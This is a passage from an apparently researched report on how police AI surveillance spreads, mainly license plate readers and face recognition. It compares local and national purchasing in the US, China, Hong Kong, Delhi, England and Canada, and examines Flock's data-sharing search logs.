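The Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of which agencies use which technologies, is more current than the federal surveys. EFF runs it with journalism students at the University of Nevada, Reno. According to its *Methodology*, an online tool assigns a volunteer a place and a technology, such as body cameras in Tulsa, and the volunteer spends 20 to 30 minutes looking for news articles, press releases or meeting minutes. Interns and EFF staff check each entry. The project also imports datasets from journalists, governments and other groups.

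In August 2026, the Atlas of Surveillance's *About* page reported more than 15,000 data points in over 6,000 jurisdictions. According to EFF, a 2019 pilot had produced 250 data points, and the first national version, in 2020, had about 5,000. These totals don't show how fast surveillance has grown, because they also rise when more volunteers look for it. A system that a city has dropped may stay in the database if no reporter wrote about its end.

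A single data point in the Atlas of Surveillance can also cover several devices. One entry covers all 107 plate readers in Victorville, California. Another, for Northport, Alabama, covers two Flock readers that the police bought in 2020 and the department's access to cameras that homeowner associations maintain.

The Atlas is most useful for finding out whether a particular department has a particular system. It is weaker evidence on how departments usually get these systems, because many of the volunteers' assignments start from a commercial database of government purchases. The project therefore finds purchased systems more easily than those provided as gifts or free trials.

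### Why departments adopt it

*Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy* (Strom, 2016) examined whether police departments buy technology to carry out a policing strategy, such as hot-spot policing (concentrating officers where crimes cluster) or community policing (relying on cooperation with residents). Two research organizations surveyed more than 1,200 agencies and visited some of them, with funding from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency.

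Strom found little connection nationally between agencies' strategies and their purchases. Agencies seemed to buy "ad hoc", influenced by their executives' decisions, perceived needs, community demands and available funding. But agencies that emphasized predictive policing were more likely to use plate readers, and so were large agencies that emphasized hot-spot or community policing. Hendrix and colleagues found similar results, but they appear to have analyzed the same survey, so the two studies shouldn't count as separate evidence.

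Haskins and Chapman (2018) summarized the study for the institute in *Harmonizing Police Technology Acquisitions with Policing Strategy*. They wrote that departments that buy this way may never integrate the technology with the rest of their work, may become disillusioned with it, and may then fail to fund it. If so, some departments will drop technology they bought haphazardly even without an oversight ordinance.

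Strom's list of influences doesn't include vendors, though a vendor could benefit from a customer without a plan. The list would fit a department that bought plate readers because residents complained about car theft. But it can't rule out vendor influence, because a chief who hears about a product at a sales demonstration may later sincerely describe the purchase as meeting a need.

Schuck (2015), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Surveillance Cameras in Law Enforcement*, used data from more than 2,500 agencies and found that stakeholders inside and outside the agency had the greatest influence on adoption. "Stakeholders" is too broad a category to show who started a purchase. Schuck also found that agencies dropped technologies as well as adding them. The study covered cameras in general, including those in vehicles and mobile devices, and not AI surveillance specifically.

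Lum and colleagues thought that federal and state funding, advocacy by police leaders and the technology's intuitive appeal had probably driven the adoption of plate readers. Advocacy by police leaders leads to imitation when chiefs adopt what other chiefs recommend. The role of funding is consistent with the Texas grants and with Oliver and Kugler's finding that only 18.5% of departments thought they had enough money for the technology they needed.

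Body cameras are a useful comparison because small towns adopted them readily. *Understanding Body-Worn Camera Diffusion in U.S. Policing* (2020), based on a survey of 665 municipal police executives, found that an agency's size and region helped predict whether it had them. Departments in a region may copy their neighbors, but they may also share state laws, grant programs and sales representatives. Oliver and Kugler suggested that a 2015 federal funding program and public pressure for accountability might explain why the smallest places had the most body cameras. If they are right, small departments can adopt technology quickly when they get outside funding.

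The most consistent finding in these surveys is that larger agencies have more AI surveillance, but this does not help distinguish between the explanations. Large cities have more crime, bigger budgets and more specialist staff, and they are also more valuable customers. The racial pattern is also hard to interpret. Oliver and Kugler found that every technology was less common in the places with the largest share of non-Hispanic white residents than in those with the smallest, but the whitest places were also the smallest and most rural.

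Knowing the order of events would help to separate these explanations. If departments imitate each other, for example, purchases should spread outward from early adopters, including to places that no salesperson had visited. But none of these surveys seems to have recorded when vendors approached departments, when neighboring departments bought or whether crime had risen beforehand, so their results fit vendor influence, imitation, crime and local demand about equally well.

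The apparent jump after 2020 is a little more informative. In 2020, half of the departments without face recognition had never seriously considered it, so a good sales pitch or a lower price could have made a difference. The Congressional Research Service cited estimates of $15,000 to $20,000 for a new plate reader, a lot for a department with eight officers. According to Truthout, Flock leases its cameras instead of selling them, which spreads the cost over time. Vendors may therefore have driven much of the growth by offering police a cheaper way to get something they already wanted, rather than by persuading them to want it.

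Flock Safety's stated goal is to put plate readers in every city in the United States, according to the ACLU of Indiana, which opposes the plan. That goal isn't evidence that Flock controls demand, and the company has had setbacks. It announced in *An Important Update on Our Team* that it was cutting its staff by 28% and refocusing on drones, plate readers and community safety.

### How large Flock is

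In mid-2026 the ACLU put the number of installed Flock devices at 80,000 to 100,000 and the number of law enforcement agencies using them at more than 5,000, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Together the devices made more than 20 billion scans a month. That June, *Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US* (Popa, 2026) reported more than 100,000 cameras. Flock's own figures are higher, at about 120,000 cameras and 7,000 agencies, according to mitú's *Flock Cameras Are Everywhere Now, and People Are Fighting Back*.

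Flock's count of its cameras is probably about right, and the ACLU's range now looks low. In September 2026, DeFlock The USA, a campaign against the cameras, went through a researcher's dataset and found 123,638 Flock cameras in service. Its *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) explained that a higher number in circulation had included devices that were never built. The campaign could have used the more alarming figure, so its agreement with the company is fairly convincing.

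Some of the disagreement is about timing. Truthout's estimate of about 80,000 cameras seems to be older than the others, since it put Flock in 42 states and the newer reports put it in 49. The counts also cover different things. The September dataset included 15,807 acoustic sensors, which count as devices but not as cameras. Volunteers with the DeFlock project had mapped roughly 90,000 plate readers, according to the campaign site Ban Flock Cameras, but that number isn't limited to Flock, and Motorola's Vigilant, Axon, Genetec and others also sell plate readers. The map also leaves out cameras that volunteers haven't found, and some agencies keep the locations secret.

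A national total can also include cameras that no government bought. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, points out that homeowner associations are Flock customers, and that Home Depot and Lowe's give police access through Flock to data from hundreds of cameras.

Flock's share of police agencies depends on which agencies are included in the total. Its 7,000 agencies are said to be about 40% of the country's police departments, which is right if the total is the 17,541 state and local agencies in the 2018 census. But that census included specialized agencies. Goodison (2022), in *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020*, counted about 14,700 general-purpose agencies, such as local police and sheriffs' offices. If nearly all of Flock's customers are of this kind, its share is closer to half. Using the ACLU's figure of 5,000 agencies, the share is 29% to 34%, depending on the total.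 By any of these figures, the share of agencies that Flock alone now serves is larger than the share that had plate readers of any brand in 2020.

### Local and federal buying compared

Measured by the number of devices, plate readers have spread mainly through local buying. Federal agencies used them first, with the Border Patrol starting in the late 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service, and police departments adopted them more widely in the 2000s. But Flock's network now has around 120,000 cameras, and most of its key clients are law enforcement agencies, many of them small local departments. Attributing the spread mainly to local buying assumes that private customers own only a minority of the cameras. It also counts a camera as local when a city signed for it but a state or federal grant paid.

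Federal programs rely partly on this local equipment. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) describes its national plate reader program as a network of equipment owned by the DEA, other federal agencies, and state, local and tribal police. Each agency signs an agreement on how the data may be used and shared. The Marshals Service has used its partners' plate readers to find wanted people. Adding up the local and federal networks would therefore count some cameras twice.

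Federal agencies also share information with local ones. The FBI compiles a national hot list of license plates and sends it to police agencies, updating it twice a day. A town with a plate reader can connect it to this list, which gives towns more reason to buy even a single camera.

Only 4% of sheriffs' offices regularly used face recognition in 2020, and a department can get results without buying anything. The FBI sometimes searches its large face database for local police who ask. In Oliver and Kugler's survey, only six departments named the supplier of their face recognition system, and four of those named shared government systems, such as Pennsylvania's JNET, instead of a company. Six answers prove little, but they suggest that local purchases explain less about the spread of face recognition than about the spread of plate readers.

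Counting the people covered gives more weight to large buyers, because a purchase by a city of a million affects far more people than purchases by dozens of villages. By this measure, plate readers still spread mainly through local government, but mostly through big cities and counties. For face recognition, the measure gives more weight to federal and state systems, because a single database can hold the faces of people from the whole country. But coverage is a poor measure of how heavily agencies use a technology. On site visits, Strom's researchers found that two agencies could have the same technology and use it very differently.

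Spending is the hardest measure of spread to use, because an inexpensive technology can become nearly universal without ever being a major budget item. Flock had $300 million in sales in 2024, according to Truthout. Even if state and local police had paid all of it, that would be about 0.2% of what state and local governments spent on policing in 2023.

A fair comparison of local and federal buyers would need figures for federal spending on the same technologies. The Congressional Research Service found no public documents with comprehensive details of how Justice Department agencies use plate readers. The immigration agencies, which are part of Homeland Security, may well spend more. Without matching totals, we can't tell from spending whether local or federal buyers are ahead. Even a complete set of contracts could mislead, because a federal agency that can search local cameras has less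 reason to buy its own, so its contracts would understate its surveillance. Federal grants also pay for some local purchases, so local spending totals would overstate how much of the money is local.

Counting searches gives the most weight to agencies that own few or no cameras. An agency with no cameras can search thousands of them through a sharing network, while a town that installed ten cameras to catch car thieves may run only a few of the searches that include its data.

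## Comparisons between countries

Local governments buy much of the surveillance equipment in China, as they do in the United States. But Chinese local governments buy it under national programs that require them to build camera networks, so the main decision can be national even when the purchase is local. English and Canadian police forces have more freedom to choose, and research from Canada offers some evidence on whether vendors, other police forces or the public influence them most.

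### Chinese counties and national programs

ChinaFile, an online magazine from the Asia Society, collected about 76,000 notices that Chinese government bodies posted between 2004 and May 2020 for surveillance technology purchases. Agencies post these notices so that companies can bid, and some attach long explanations of what the equipment is for. According to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, the number of notices rose by nearly 1,900% from 2010 to 2019, although agencies may also have become more diligent about posting them. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the country's total, bought surveillance equipment. Face recognition came late, with the phrase "human face" appearing in only one award notice from 2009 but in about 470 from 2019.

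ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* sorted roughly 22,000 award notices by the buyer's name. About 65% of the buyers were police, 16% were general government offices and 6% were the urban management bureaus that keep order on the streets. Most of the rest were Communist Party bodies. These shares partly reflect ChinaFile's search, which covered only purchases by bodies that national plans had made responsible for surveillance. If a school or a state-owned bank bought cameras, the notice probably isn't in the dataset.

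China's central government made the plans. The Ministry of Public Security oversaw a program called Safe Cities from 2003, which led to Skynet two years later. In 2015, nine state and Party bodies issued the policy behind Project Sharp Eyes, which extended surveillance to rural areas and aimed to cover all "key public spaces" with video by the end of 2020.

Local officials still had a lot to decide. In 2019 Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong province, planned to add 300 face recognition cameras to the more than 1,100 cameras it had ordered since 2006. The office in charge listed human needs, such as food, transportation and entertainment, and chose the entrances of places that meet them, including kindergartens and a martial arts gym. Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras that year but specified face recognition for only five, three at the bus station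 and two at a temple popular with tourists. In Shunde, a district next to Xiqiao, officials wrote that national and provincial guidance had helped determine where such cameras went.

Local governments also seem to have paid most of the cost. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* added up more than 14.3 billion renminbi (about $2.1 billion) in purchases that mentioned Sharp Eyes, while the central government had distributed 3.1 billion renminbi to the program by the end of 2017. The figures cover different periods, so they don't give an exact split. Zhoukou, a city of 11 million in Henan province, spent 270 million renminbi on surveillance in 2018, almost as much as its education budget. Shawan county in Xinjiang, which had less to spend, listed a budget of zero in its procurement notice because a public-private partnership would cover the estimated 105 million renminbi. A feasibility study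 suggested hanging advertising screens on the camera posts.

Different people can decide whether a place should have surveillance cameras, how many to buy, where to put them and which company to use. An American city council can, in principle, decide all of this. In China, national leaders have decided that there will be cameras, and local officials decide much of the rest. Local police report up through several levels to the Ministry of Public Security, and Party commissions supervise them at each level. A county could presumably buy slowly or cheaply, but it would be in no position to refuse a camera network. Its residents have even less say. Albert Fox Cahn, founder of an American group that campaigns against surveillance, told ChinaFile that other governments also have reasons to monitor people, but that in China "there's no countervailing price to doing so openly".

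Leaving the purchases to local officials creates a problem for Beijing, because thousands of separate orders produce systems that don't work together. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the research organization RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralized authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. They call AI a workaround because it can give the central government a better view without restructuring these agencies.

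China's newest purchases follow the same pattern. In 2024, after a series of violent attacks, the public security minister issued a directive. Local authorities have since been adding AI to old cameras to detect erratic driving or crowds forming. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarizes a Financial Times review of more than a dozen procurement documents. One, from Yaodu in Sichuan province, is for about 175 cameras with video analysis. Another, from police in Datong, lists cameras that identify people's gender, posture and clothing.

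### Unrest as a motive

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese police buy more face recognition after local unrest. If Beijing made every decision, purchases should follow the national programs and have little to do with local events.

They started with almost three million contracts that Chinese government bodies signed between 2013 and 2019, and matched them with a list of 7,837 companies that make face recognition products. This produced 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. The main analysis left out central and provincial buyers and kept those at the level of the prefecture, an administrative area that usually contains several counties. For unrest, the economists used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and found 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then estimated this equation:

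$$AI_{i,t+1} = \beta \, Unrest_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *i* is a prefecture and *t* is a quarter of a year, so the equation relates unrest in one quarter to police purchases in the next. The term α removes anything that affected all prefectures in the same quarter, and γ removes lasting differences between prefectures. *X* stands for local characteristics such as population, economic output and government revenue, ε is the unexplained remainder, and β is the effect of interest.

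An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, or about 18 more events in a quarter, led to about 0.20 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and rose substantially in the quarter after it, so police seem to have been reacting to events. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

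Something else, such as a local economic shock, could have caused both the unrest and the spending. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular prefecture also protest, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy face recognition. When the researchers counted only the unrest that could be predicted from the weather, the estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38. However, this method splits the data at random, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24. The simpler estimate of 0.20 is therefore probably closer to the truth, but the weather test still makes it more likely that unrest causes purchases.

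The purchases also seem to have helped the government limit unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect.

Because α removes nationwide changes in each quarter, it also removes much of the effect of the national programs. The study can therefore explain why one prefecture bought more than another after a protest, but not why nearly all of them were buying. The matching is also imprecise. For example, Hikvision counts as a face recognition company, so a police order for its ordinary equipment could be counted as a face recognition contract.

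Even so, this is better evidence of local demand than anything from the United States so far, because it establishes the order of events. The demand came from officials who wanted to control residents, not from the residents. Officials sometimes seek out vendors. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published a list from the city of Xiamen of more than 100 ways city departments would like to use AI, with a contact for each. Most are mundane, like catching errors in paperwork, but several from the city's districts involve surveillance.

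Two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, a Chinese company was producing about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Local purchases may therefore have helped the technology spread to other countries, although the study found only 176 export deals in all.

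### Hong Kong and Delhi

Hong Kong has a single police force, funded by the territory's government, so its districts don't buy police technology and could not have opted out of the force's camera network. The force launched the network, called SmartView, in 2024 and activated face recognition across it on November 16, 2026. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reported that the software would also monitor crowds and read license plates. According to Zhao's *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, the police said that officers would review anything the system flagged and that the force would keep personal data for no more than six months.

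A city's elected government may also have no control over the police force that serves it. Delhi's police use face recognition to match suspects with photographs in databases, according to *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024). India's national home ministry funds and controls this force, so the city's elected government had no power to refuse the technology. Elsewhere in India, the states are responsible for policing. In Hyderabad, objections to face recognition went to court, where the police chief denied in 2023 that the force was using it for mass surveillance.

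### England and Wales

England and Wales come closer to the American pattern. They have 43 regional police forces, whose chief constables make their own operational decisions. In the 2010s the South Wales force and London's Metropolitan Police began using live face recognition to check passers-by against a watchlist, although Parliament had passed no law specifically about it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the South Wales force had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The force later resumed using the technology under new rules.

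The national government became more involved after several police forces had already adopted the technology. In August 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, announced ten face recognition vans for seven forces. On November 4, 2026, it promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

London's police ran a six-month pilot in the borough of Croydon without waiting for these laws. Officers remotely monitored cameras on lampposts and similar structures. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that the force would put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wanted the force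 to stop using the cameras until Parliament had legislated.

The police force chose the technology, and its budget comes from national grants and local taxes. The mayor's office sets that budget and could refuse to pay for the technology. A borough council can object, but it doesn't run the police. National government could have stopped the forces at any time and mostly chose not to, which was a much weaker kind of decision than ordering them to buy.

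Peters (2026) reports in *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* that councils in England are also increasing their own use of face recognition and have asked for more regulation of it. A council that wants to use the technology may well prefer national rules, because they would clarify what is legal.

### Vendors, peers and the public in Canada

In *The Acquisition and Implementation of Risk Technologies by Canadian Police Services*, Hill (2024) asked police directly what influences their decisions about technology, using a survey and interviews with 11 people who work or had worked in policing. Hill also reviewed 71 strategic plans. The survey went to 105 police services, and 27 people responded, many of whom skipped questions. It covered any digital technology that collects large amounts of data for assessing risk, including body cameras, the most common recent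 purchase, as well as AI surveillance. Among the services that answered each question, 12 of 16 had used plate readers in the past two years, 2 of 13 had used face recognition, and none of 16 had used gunshot detection.

Fifteen respondents said how they had chosen the make and model of their latest purchase, and they could give several answers:

| Influence | Respondents (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Another department in the same police service | 10 |
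| What other police services were doing | 7 |
| A grant or other outside funder specified the product | 5 |
| Vendor websites | 4 |
| Government or professional publications | 4 |
| An approach from a vendor | 2 |
| A vendor's exhibit at a conference | 2 |

These survey answers suggest that peers matter more than vendors, but vendors have a bigger role in the interviews. Every interviewee mentioned trade shows and vendor conferences as an influence, and one complained that chiefs go to them and see a "really shiny thing" before anyone has worked out what problem it would solve. The two results are compatible, because the survey asked how police had picked a particular product, and they may have first got the idea of buying that kind of product at a trade show. People may also be reluctant to say that a salesperson persuaded them.

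All the interviewees also said that they looked at what other police services had done. Smaller services tended to let larger ones go first. One interviewee described their service as "generally a late adopter" that buys what has worked elsewhere. This makes it hard to separate imitation from marketing, since a vendor that sells to one large service may win several smaller ones with little extra effort. It also means that smaller services usually rely on someone else's opinion of the product rather than on a study of whether it works.

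Public pressure had a narrower effect. Interviewees said it had pushed them toward body cameras, which people wanted because they hoped to hold the police accountable. The interviews give little evidence that the public asked for plate readers or face recognition. "We don't engage the public so much," one interviewee said. "We do when it becomes contentious."

Every interviewee also mentioned money, and some had provincial grants. Police services in this country normally choose for themselves what to buy, but governments have sometimes removed that choice, as when the national telecommunications regulator required a new 911 system.

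Some acquisitions hardly involve a decision by the police service. Hill and O'Connor (2024), in *Towards a Macro-Level Theoretical Understanding of Police Services' Acquisition of Risk Technologies*, describe how several members of Canadian police services accepted free trials of Clearview AI's face recognition software, apparently without oversight and possibly without their leaders' knowledge. The paper connects this to the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which problems and solutions accumulate separately and are matched more or less by chance. The model fits the haphazard buying that surveys found in the United States. It also leaves vendors plenty of room to influence what police adopt, because offering a free trial adds to the available solutions.

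### Which parts of the claim hold up

| Place | Buyer | Funder | Level of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Police departments, cities and counties | Local budgets, state and federal grants, donors | Mostly local |
| Mainland China | Local police and governments | Mostly local budgets, some central subsidies | National, with local choice of scale and location |
| Hong Kong | The territory's police force | The territory's government | The whole territory |
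| Delhi | The city's police force | National government | National |
| England and Wales | Regional police forces | National grants and local taxes | Regional at first, increasingly national |
| Canada | Municipal and regional police services | Local budgets, some provincial grants | Mostly the police service |

There is fairly good evidence that AI surveillance spreads mainly through local purchases in mainland China, where procurement records are extensive. In Canada and in England and Wales, local or regional police forces clearly choose the technology, but nobody seems to have measured what share of it comes from their purchases. AI surveillance can also spread without local buyers, as it has in Hong Kong.

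AI surveillance has spread without a national decision in only a few countries. National bodies made that decision in China, and they are increasingly doing so in England and Wales. Local buying therefore isn't evidence of local control. Requiring a city council to vote on each purchase can restrain police only if the council is free to vote no, and a Chinese county government is not free to refuse.

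The evidence gives the least support to the claim that vendors determine how quickly AI surveillance spreads. Chinese police bought more of it after unrest, and Canadian police cited other police services more often than vendor approaches as a reason for adopting it. But no study in this report compares places that vendors approached with places they didn't.

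## Data-sharing logs: how local purchases form a national network

A town that rents a few Flock cameras can also search tens of thousands of cameras elsewhere if it lets police in those places search its own. Flock's software logs each search, and reporters, researchers and advocacy groups have obtained these logs through public records requests. Much of what the public knows about how police use this national network comes from them.

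### How a search works

After a Flock camera reads a plate, the record goes into the company's central database. Each customer's cameras and data make up what Flock calls a "network", and the customer chooses who else can search it. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study of police records in Washington State, describes the settings:

| Setting | Who can search the city's cameras |
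|---|---|
| One-to-one | Agencies the city has approved by name |
| Statewide lookup | Agencies in the same state that use the statewide setting |
| National lookup | Agencies across the country that use the national setting |

A city can also share with agencies within a certain distance, or with nobody. It can turn on national lookup by checking a single box. RANGE Media, a news outlet in Spokane, explains that agencies elsewhere can then search the city's cameras without asking.

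Flock lets police search nationally only if they open their own cameras to every other department that does the same. Flock said in August 2025 that 75% of its police customers had joined, according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden described in the 404 Media report *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*. A department with ten cameras gains access to far more cameras than it shares, and each new customer makes the network more useful to the next. This may help explain Flock's growth. It also makes vendor influence harder to separate from local demand, because what a department wants to buy depends partly on what other departments have already bought.

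An officer looking for a car enters a plate number or a description, along with a range of dates. The officer must also give a reason, often a single word. The software then searches every network the officer's agency can access.

Flock records the search in two logs. The officer's agency sees it in an "organization audit" of searches by its own users. Every agency whose cameras the officer searched sees it in a "network audit" of searches by outsiders. In the logs that the University of Washington researchers collected, entries listed the user, agency, time, plate, reason, and number of networks and cameras searched, but not the results.

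A national search appears in thousands of network audits, so one small town's log can show what police across the country have been looking for. For the same reason, adding up different cities' totals would count the same searches many times. EFF reported that San Jose's police and other California agencies searched San Jose's data 3,965,519 times in about a year, but many of those officers probably had no particular interest in San Jose.

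### What police search for

EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches that more than 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Police in Beaumont, Texas, searched 1,774 networks on the day of the June "No Kings" marches against the Trump administration, giving "KINGS DAY PROTEST" as the reason. A few searches were meant to protect protesters, including 22 by an officer in Wichita, Kansas, who was following up a tip that someone planned to harm them.

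Even a thousand protest searches would be less than 0.01% of the total, although EFF could count only searches where the officer mentioned a protest or a related term. The logs are more informative about routine use. Officers often search thousands of networks with no reason to think the car has left the region, presumably because a national search takes no more effort than a local one.

Buford City Schools in Georgia has about 6,000 students and its own police. EFF found that between January 2025 and March 2026 these officers ran more than 375 searches, over half their total, to check whether families lived in the district. Some of these searches covered over 5,800 networks. A school spokesperson defended the practice as a way to stop residency fraud. EFF also found 26 agencies that had used the network to look into noise complaints. A council that approved cameras to catch car thieves probably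 did not anticipate these uses, often by officers in another state.

The search that drew the most attention came from Johnson County, Texas, in May 2025. An officer looking for a woman who had ended a pregnancy entered "had an abortion, search for female" and searched 6,809 networks with 83,345 cameras, including cameras in Yakima and Prosser in Washington State, where abortion is legal. Police said they were searching for a missing person, but EFF obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a death investigation and consulted prosecutors about possible charges.

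### Washington State and the Border Patrol

Washington's Keep Washington Working law bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement. In July 2025 the University of Washington researchers began asking 48 police agencies for their Flock logs and sharing settings, and received records from 35. They found three ways immigration authorities can benefit from local cameras.

At least eight agencies had shared their cameras one-to-one with the Border Patrol, an arrangement the researchers called the "front door". At least ten others had not approved the Border Patrol by name, but their logs contained its searches, through what the researchers called the "back door". Between May 9 and August 24, 2025, dozens of Border Patrol users ran thousands of searches that included Washington cameras. Some users gave "immigration" as the reason, some gave a crime such as money laundering,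 and others wrote only "investigation" or "targeting".

In a "side door" search, a local officer searches the network for someone who doesn't have access. On May 23, 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and entered "ICE" as the reason. The searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies. The researchers thought the searches almost certainly broke state law. Police in other states, where such help may be legal, ran thousands of immigration-related searches that reached Washington's cameras.

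The researchers couldn't tell how the Border Patrol had gained back-door access. Flock might have given it special access, or the cities might have turned on national lookup. Records from Renton, near Seattle, fit the second explanation. Renton's police listed 91 organizations that shared data with them, but their officers had searched as many as 6,511 networks. Under Flock's rules, that should have been possible only if Renton had opened its own cameras to national searches.

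Even if Renton did, its police may not have realized they were giving the Border Patrol access. Flock had insisted that it had no federal contracts, then admitted in August 2025 that it had been running a pilot program with two federal agencies, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025). The institute is a libertarian law firm challenging Flock cameras in court.

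The logs from Olympia, Mount Vernon and Kittitas County contained no Border Patrol searches and no immigration searches by other police. The researchers thought this was because all three agencies shared data only within Washington. That is plausible for the two cities, but the study's table lists out-of-state organizations with access to Kittitas County's cameras, and the study covers only one month of that county's logs.

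The study doesn't show that a Washington camera led to anyone's arrest, because the logs don't include results. The same center later linked immigration cases to state licensing records. Axios' *Driver data used for immigration arrests, UW reveals* (2026) reported that federal agencies had queried those records nearly 2.7 million times between January and November 2025, and that researchers had confirmed at least nine immigration enforcement cases tied to the searches. Licensing records identify a car's owner, while plate readers show where the car has been. Turning off every Flock camera in Washington would not have limited access to the licensing records.

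### Mountain View

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, had been more careful than most cities. Its council approved a contract with Flock in May 2024, and its policy let other California agencies search the camera data only with approval from the police chief or a deputy. About 75 agencies had this approval. State law also prohibited sharing the data with agencies outside California.

Mountain View's first Flock camera went live on August 14, 2024, and was open to national lookup until November. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) lists two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, two Air Force bases and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area among the agencies that searched it. The city said that Flock had turned on the setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. Flock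 hadn't kept records from that period, so it couldn't determine whether any of the searches had found Mountain View data.

Statewide lookup lasted much longer, staying on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras until January 5, 2026. Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) found that more than 250 agencies without approval had run roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025. The purpose of these searches is unknown, because the police redacted the reasons before releasing the log.

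The city credited the discovery to its own audit, but Police Chief Mike Canfield acknowledged that the Voice's request for the records the previous July had helped prompt a deeper review. Earlier audits had mostly checked searches by the city's own officers. Canfield said he couldn't explain why the problem wasn't caught sooner.

Mountain View had approved agencies one by one, but they still included the police department in El Cajon, which California's attorney general was suing for allegedly sharing plate data with other states. El Cajon had run about 7,000 searches of Mountain View's data in a year. Mountain View cut off the department's access on the day the Voice asked about it.

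Canfield turned off all the cameras on February 2. In *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield* (2026), he wrote that the cameras had helped solve crimes, but added, "I personally no longer have confidence in this particular vendor". On February 24, after dozens of residents had spoken against Flock, the council voted unanimously to end the contract. The city had paid $154,650 for it.

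One council member raised the possibility of letting police keep searching Flock's database without contributing any cameras. Colleagues rejected the idea because they didn't want to maintain a relationship with the company after ending the contract. Flock's spokesperson told the Mountain View Voice that the company had changed its system in California to block searches from other states and that it hoped to work with the city again.

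Other places had similar surprises, which makes the police account more believable, though police had an obvious reason to blame the vendor and seventeen months is a long time not to notice a setting. The police chief of Mill Valley, north of San Francisco, said the city had joined statewide lookup inadvertently. In Palo Alto, next to Mountain View, officials said in public meetings that, as far as they knew, agencies from other states couldn't search the city's data. Records obtained by The Almanac, a local newspaper, later contradicted them. The Palo Alto Police Department (2026) replied that no data had reached those agencies, and that it had found no searches by immigration authorities or for an improper purpose.

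### Flock's answer, and its change of August 2025

Flock says its customers control the sharing. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Flock Safety's founder and chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote that communities and their elected officials, not a private company, should determine how police use the system. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights quotes Langley's summary: "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision."

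If the city is right that Flock turned on the national setting, Mountain View is strong evidence against Flock's description of how the settings worked. They may have worked as described elsewhere, but an agency could hardly make an informed decision about federal access while the pilot program was undisclosed.

In August 2025 Flock paused the pilot and put federal agencies in a separate, labeled category, so a city now knows when it is giving one of them access. Flock also said in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that it would no longer add federal agencies to statewide or national lookup. They can still ask a city for one-to-one access, except in California and Virginia, where Flock Safety's *Policy Pulse* says they can't get data at all.

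The pause seems to have closed the back door. The last Border Patrol search in the Washington study is from August 24, the day before Flock announced the pause, although none of the study's logs run past August. But the pause did not stop local officers from searching on others' behalf. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* had already found more than 4,000 searches by state and local police that were for immigration purposes or at the request of federal authorities. The University of Washington researchers cite an account that in June 2025, agents from Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, and other agencies sent emails to lists of police officers asking for Flock searches, and officers in several western Washington jurisdictions ran them.

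Search logs from two towns near San Francisco cover the period after Flock's change. The Ark, a local newspaper, examined Belvedere's logs for October to December 2025 and found 3,150 searches by 15 California agencies that were linked to federal bodies. Most of the examples it gave involved drug or firearms cases, not immigration, but Concord police had cited Homeland Security Investigations.

In Mill Valley, eight agencies ran 1,013 federally linked searches in October. The city cut its sharing list to six agencies in November, and The Ark found no more such searches that month or in December. Langley therefore has a point, since a city can greatly reduce this kind of access by sharing with fewer agencies. But its own police may then lose access to other cities' cameras.

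California law prohibits police from giving license plate data to federal agencies, even indirectly, but the practice has continued. Santa Cruz Local's *Dozens of California agencies shared license plate data with feds* (2025) found thousands of searches that appeared to be on behalf of agencies involved in immigration enforcement. Some local agencies have gone further and lent federal officers their logins, according to EFF.

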